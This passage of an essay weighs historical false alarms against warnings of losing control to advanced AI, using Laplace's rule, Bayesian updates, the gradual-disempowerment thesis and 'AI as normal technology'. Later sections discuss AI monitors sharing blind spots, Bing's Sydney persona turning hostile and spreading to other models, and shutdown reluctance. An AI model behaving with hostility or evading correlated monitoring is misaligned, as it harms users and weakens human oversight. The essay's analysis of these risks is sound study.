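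A prediction that describes a mechanism can still be wrong. North described how bad data would spread from bank to bank, and was wrong. Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail, while the weaker ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. The programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about the industry he worked in, scored 4.5 out of 9 for forecasts he made in 2004. Memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft's leaders described the future of the internet also impressed Luu, though they were too loosely dated to grade. But Luu chose Yegge and the Microsoft leaders from memory because he already thought they had done well, and Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead. Steve Ballmer, who was running Microsoft when the iPhone appeared, also knew the industry well, but he said the phone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

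A forecaster's expertise helps only with the parts of a forecast it covers. Yourdon understood how programs fail, but his prediction depended on how cities cope when they do. Wiener was an authority on automatic control, but his forecast of mass unemployment depended on economics. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists and thought being a physicist gave him an advantage, yet most of his predictions about computers and medicine that Luu checked were wrong. Bainbridge limited her forecast to what she had studied, which made it less dramatic and easier to get right.

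The better forecasters also went back over their mistakes. Yegge thought readers had graded his predictions too generously. Kurzweil and Ehrlich moved their dates but kept their methods. In 1954 Wiener softened his forecast of unemployment, but in 1963 he declared it confirmed. Yourdon did better on the morning of 1 January 2000, when he admitted he might have exaggerated.

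## How much weight the record gives to warnings about advanced AI

Sceptics now cite evidence like Edward Yourdon's admission that he might have exaggerated to argue against warnings about advanced AI. They reason that people have predicted ruin through machines for more than a century, and that since it has not come, new warnings deserve little credence.

### The argument from false alarms

In *The doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 imagines a sceptic who lists old fears, such as that television would stop people reading and coffee shops would destroy the social order. The sceptic concludes that the path of innovation "is lined with skulls of would be doomsayers". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has also made the comparison with coffee. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how, after the First World War, nearly every Western thinker feared that ever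 more powerful weapons would destroy civilization. Civilization survived, but the next war killed tens of millions of people, so it is hard to call that fear a false alarm.

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, criticized the coffee comparison in his essay *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He says one groundless fear shows only that some fears are groundless, which everybody already knew. He argues that a longer list of groundless fears would not settle the matter either, because people have also taken real dangers too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. A sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

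It also matters how the sceptic found the example. Alexander imagines someone arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the speaker went looking for Russian strengths, the tanks are almost no evidence, since Russia was bound to be better at something. They would be slight evidence if the speaker had picked an aspect of the war at random. People who mention coffee were presumably looking for a fear that proved unfounded. Coffee is a poor example of one, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organize the French Revolution.

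He admits that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, has pointed out that Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. Rutherford's mistake is no better evidence about AI than the example of coffee.

Alexander's criticism is strong against a single anecdote but weaker against a sceptic who has graded many predictions and can explain why they failed. The best version of the sceptical argument is that Forster, Yourdon, North and, in 1949, Wiener all underestimated how much people would adapt, and that anyone who predicts disaster from AI may well make the same mistake. This argument doesn't depend on the number of past false alarms.

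### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of the new warnings can reply that a failed prediction counts only against claims of the same kind. North was wrong about banks passing one another bad dates, but that error has little to do with whether people could overrule a machine more capable than they are.

This is reasonable, but anyone can narrow a reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison, until it is empty. North could have said in 1998 that no earlier computer fault had threatened every country on the same night. It is fairer to divide a new warning into its assumptions and compare each one with earlier claims that relied on it. The assumption that people will find no way around a failure has a poor record with every technology considered so far.

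Another reply is that most predictions of machine control depended on abilities that machines lacked. Kaczynski's predicted drift into dependence, for example, assumed machines that could do everything better than people, so the absence of machine rule is hardly evidence for or against it. Good and Moravec also predicted when machines would gain such abilities, and both gave dates that were too early. This reply will weaken as machines improve. If they come to do nearly everything better than people and people still overrule them easily, Kaczynski will have been wrong.

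The third reply is that nobody could have recorded a catastrophe that ended record-keeping. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow". If half of 1,000 planets like ours had an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and the other half had a risk of 2 percent, about 445 of the safer planets and 47 of the dangerous ones would still have people after 117 years. Historians on all 492, including the 47 dangerous ones, would find that no extinction had ever happened on their planet.

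Even so, a historian who did not know which kind of planet she lived on should guess the safer kind, because about nine in ten survivors live there. Some philosophers reject this reasoning when there is only one planet. The reply also applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. People living under machines they could not overrule could still write about it, and nobody in the past has done so. The reply is most convincing for nuclear war, where one mistake could have ended the record and historians have found several near misses.

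### Laplace's rule

In the 1770s the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that turns a clean record into a probability. It starts by treating every possible yearly risk, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. Each quiet year then makes the high risks less plausible. After *n* quiet years, the chance of at least one disaster in the next *m* years is

m / (n + m + 1).

Forster published his story in 1909, and the 117 years since then have passed without a permanent collapse. The chance of one in the next 25 years is therefore

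25 / (117 + 25 + 1) = 25 / 143 ≈ 17%.

This is higher than most sceptics would like, but it depends heavily on when the count begins.

| Start of the count | Quiet years | Chance of collapse in the next 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Butler's letter, 1863 | 163 | 13% |
| Forster's story, 1909 | 117 | 17% |
| Wiener's letter to Reuther, 1949 | 77 | 24% |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 83% |

The estimate also depends on the initial assumption about risk. In 1909, with no quiet years to count, the rule would have given an implausible 96 percent chance of permanent collapse by 1934. Statisticians sometimes use a different initial assumption that gives more weight to very low and very high risks. Under that assumption, the 17 percent estimate falls to about 9 percent.

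The larger problem is that Laplace's rule assumes the risk is the same every year. People who warn about AI reject this assumption because they think the danger grows with the machines' abilities. Suppose that the risk is 0.1 percent a year today and has always doubled every four years. Then the risk over the past 117 years adds up to only about 0.6 percent, so we would expect to have seen no collapse. But if the doubling continues, the chance of collapse in the next 25 years is about 35 percent. I have no evidence for these figures, and the absence of a collapse so far is no more likely under them than under a risk that stays near zero forever. Evidence that the risk is growing therefore has to come from something other than this record.

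Alexander discusses a similar problem with AI models. In a passage that a reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes, he imagines people who feared models of 10²³ calculations and then models of 10²⁴. They were wrong both times and now fear models of 10²⁵. If danger begins at some unknown size, the harmless models show only that it begins at a larger size than theirs. But these people have misjudged that size twice, which is a reason to trust their third estimate less.

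### A missed date and an unmet condition

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, shows how differently dated and conditional claims should affect a reader:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the theory is right) / P(evidence if it is wrong).

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

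Suppose that a reader in 2016 gave a 30 percent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, to the theory that AI soon replaces any profession whose main task it learns. If the theory was right, there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that hospitals would still be hiring radiologists ten years later, since Hinton might have been a little early. If it was wrong, the chance was perhaps 90 percent. The new odds are

(3/7) × (0.20 / 0.90) ≈ 0.095,

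so the reader's confidence should fall from 30 percent to about 9.

Now suppose that the same reader gave 30 percent to the conditional claim that people will lose control if machines do everything better than they can. In 2026 people are still in control. If machines had met no part of the condition, this would be equally likely whether the claim was right or wrong, and the reader should not change her mind at all. Machines do some things better already, so a supporter might have expected slightly more trouble by now. With probabilities of 95 and 99 percent, the new odds are

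(3/7) × (0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.411,

or about 29 percent. It would take about 36 independent observations of this kind to do as much damage as one missed date.

The probabilities are illustrative, and the 30 percent starting point is an assumption, not a result of Bayes' rule. A reader who started at 5 percent would end at about 1 percent in the first case and just under 5 percent in the second. So if someone thought machine control was far-fetched in 1995, the fact that it hasn't happened is no reason for them to think it likely now.

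Hinton has also warned that AI might take control from people. His mistake about radiologists gives good reason to distrust his timelines and his judgment of how hospitals work, but it is weak evidence about whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any machine trying to seize it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well because they need people. Companies produce what workers want because workers spend their wages on it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

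If AI does the work instead, companies and governments lose these reasons to serve people. People can lose influence without anyone deciding that they should, because each company or government that hands more work to AI gains an advantage over those that don't. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others, as when companies use their profits to influence the law. People may end up comfortable but with little say or, in a worse outcome, unable to afford land, energy or food.

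The main assumptions have close precedents.

| Assumption about AI | Closest earlier claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate more and more because each step pays | Kaczynski: people let machines make more of their decisions | Happened |
| AI works too fast for people to oversee | Wiener, 1960: fast machines do harm before people can work out what is wrong | Happened, for minutes or days at a time |
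| People stop learning skills that AI may take over | Carr: software keeps beginners from learning | Happened, in experiments |
| Displaced workers find no comparable work | Wiener, 1949: automation causes mass unemployment | Did not happen |
| People cannot reverse the damage once they see it | North: nobody can restart a dead power grid | Did not happen |

The assumptions with good precedents support only a prediction of heavy dependence on AI. To predict that people will permanently lose influence, Kulveit and colleagues also need the two assumptions whose precedents failed. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex work. A person using a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both the deciding and the arithmetic. If they are right that AI is different, Wiener's failed 1949 prediction is a poor guide,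 but Wiener also thought his machines were different from earlier ones.

They set no deadline, so the hypothesis is "not yet testable". They suggest measuring, among other things, the share of major business decisions that AI makes and the share of national income that goes to workers, which by their estimate has been around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. A large, lasting fall in workers' share would support the hypothesis, but a few years of good wages would not refute it, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

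Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people to lose their autonomy even if AI has no bad incentives and acts in everyone's best interests. In his scenario, people defer to AI because it chooses better than they do, and they lose the ability to think critically or make decisions, until they resemble adults whom a court has placed under a guardian. Experiments on learners support part of this, though nobody has shown a general decline in thinking. Krook also assumes that deference only grows, but judges in Kentucky returned to their old habits after a few years of using risk scores.

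### Would people resist?

The best sceptical argument was that forecasters leave out people's responses. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the same argument about gradual disempowerment in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who later attacked threshing machines, and the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which would make a single worldwide outcome less likely.

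Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention, but some of his examples weaken his case. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and British mills and farms mechanized anyway. Kulveit and colleagues do consider attempts to slow the process, but they expect these to lose force because a strike hurts only an employer who needs workers. If governments tax AI companies and share out the money, people escape poverty but come to rely on a state that no longer needs them.

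A small model, which neither side uses, shows where they disagree. Let *x* be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Competition increases *x* at a rate *r*, and resistance reduces it at a rate *b*, but people resist less effectively as they lose influence:

growth rate of x = r − b(1 − x).

If *r* is 6 percent a year and *b* is 10 percent, people can recover lost influence as long as they have lost less than 40 percent of it. Beyond that point, they keep losing influence despite their resistance. The Luddites and the Hollywood writers lived in societies that still needed human workers and soldiers, presumably well short of any such point, so their successes and failures are poor evidence about what would happen beyond it. But Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that such a point exists.

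Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, perhaps before it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. If he is right, a warning could help cause the harm, the reverse of a self-defeating prediction. North expected such bank runs in 1999 and they didn't happen, but a single case is weak evidence.

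### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to adapt to AI over decades, as they did to electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. They think AI faces similar delays. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

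There is good precedent for assuming that people will adopt advanced AI more slowly than predicted. Wiener, Kurzweil and Hinton all overestimated how quickly people would adopt machines. Software is an exception, since Anthropic reports that it handed most of its coding to Claude in little over a year, but hospitals and courts have far more reason to move slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI will not be able to do have worse precedents. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Brown and Duguid made similar claims about machine learning in 2000, and those claims proved wrong within about twenty years. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes both predictions, though it accepts that the labor market may change slowly until 2035. A claim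 that something will never happen can be proved wrong at any time but never confirmed, which is the reverse of the problem with undated warnings.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. Bainbridge found that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, which is a worrying precedent for such jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this. They expect someone who must approve every decision to start approving them without scrutiny, so they prefer audits, automatic limits and alarms that call a person only when necessary.

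Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control of AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their best example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the field and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license and fell behind. Market pressure works when companies pay for their own mistakes, but in Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare recipients paid for the government's mistakes, and the scheme ran for years. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to step in where companies can pass on the costs, but in this case the government itself was passing them on. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so their forecast doesn't cover Wiener's fear of machines that launch a nuclear war.

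*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes its worldview as "almost tautological". It also says it was strange that interest in the original essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because the essay's case had never depended on one model's weaknesses. That is consistent, but it also means that a very capable model would not count as evidence against the worldview. The specific predictions about forecasting, persuasion and jobs are easier to test.

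### When AI does the correcting

Earlier failures did less harm than people feared because displaced workers found new jobs, staff went back to manual methods, other systems kept working, and people repaired what had broken. AI may take over much of this work, which would affect each remedy differently.

New jobs for displaced workers are the hardest safeguard to replace. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum user points out that people moved from muscle work to brain work when machines became stronger than them, and asks what they will move to when machines take over brain work too. They could control AI, as long as another AI can't do it more cheaply. Some customers will also pay for a human nurse or musician because they want a person. But new jobs won't help displaced workers if AI fills those jobs too.

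A second AI system can serve as a backup for the first, and it may work better than tired staff with paper forms. Nobody would have to take over suddenly when out of practice, which was Bainbridge's concern. But the hospital would have no reason to keep people who could manage without either system, so it would depend on AI more than before.

Competing AI systems protect people only if they make different mistakes. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and hostile personality called Sydney. Later models learned from text that included news stories and users' posts about it. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting.

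Shared weaknesses like this matter when one system checks another. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its tasks, and a second AI misses 5 percent of those mistakes. Then 0.05 percent of tasks contain a serious mistake that neither system catches. If the two systems learned from much the same data and the second misses 60 percent of the first one's mistakes, that share rises to 0.6 percent, twelve times as high.

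AI could greatly improve ordinary repairs. A monitoring program can spot a fault in seconds, which would help with Wiener's problem of people understanding too late. It might have connected the false shortfalls in Horizon to Fujitsu's error log years before the sub-postmasters' expert did. In such cases people know what a working system looks like, so they can check the repair. Checking would be much harder if AI systems had gradually stopped serving people's interests. People might then need another AI to identify the problem and test the repair, with no independent way to verify its findings.

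Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some safeguards that don't depend on an AI's judgment, such as automatic shutdowns, strict limits on what a program can access, and actions that people can undo. If hospitals and power grids relied on the AI, a shutdown would do much more harm than a halt in share trading, and the people in charge would be more reluctant to order one.
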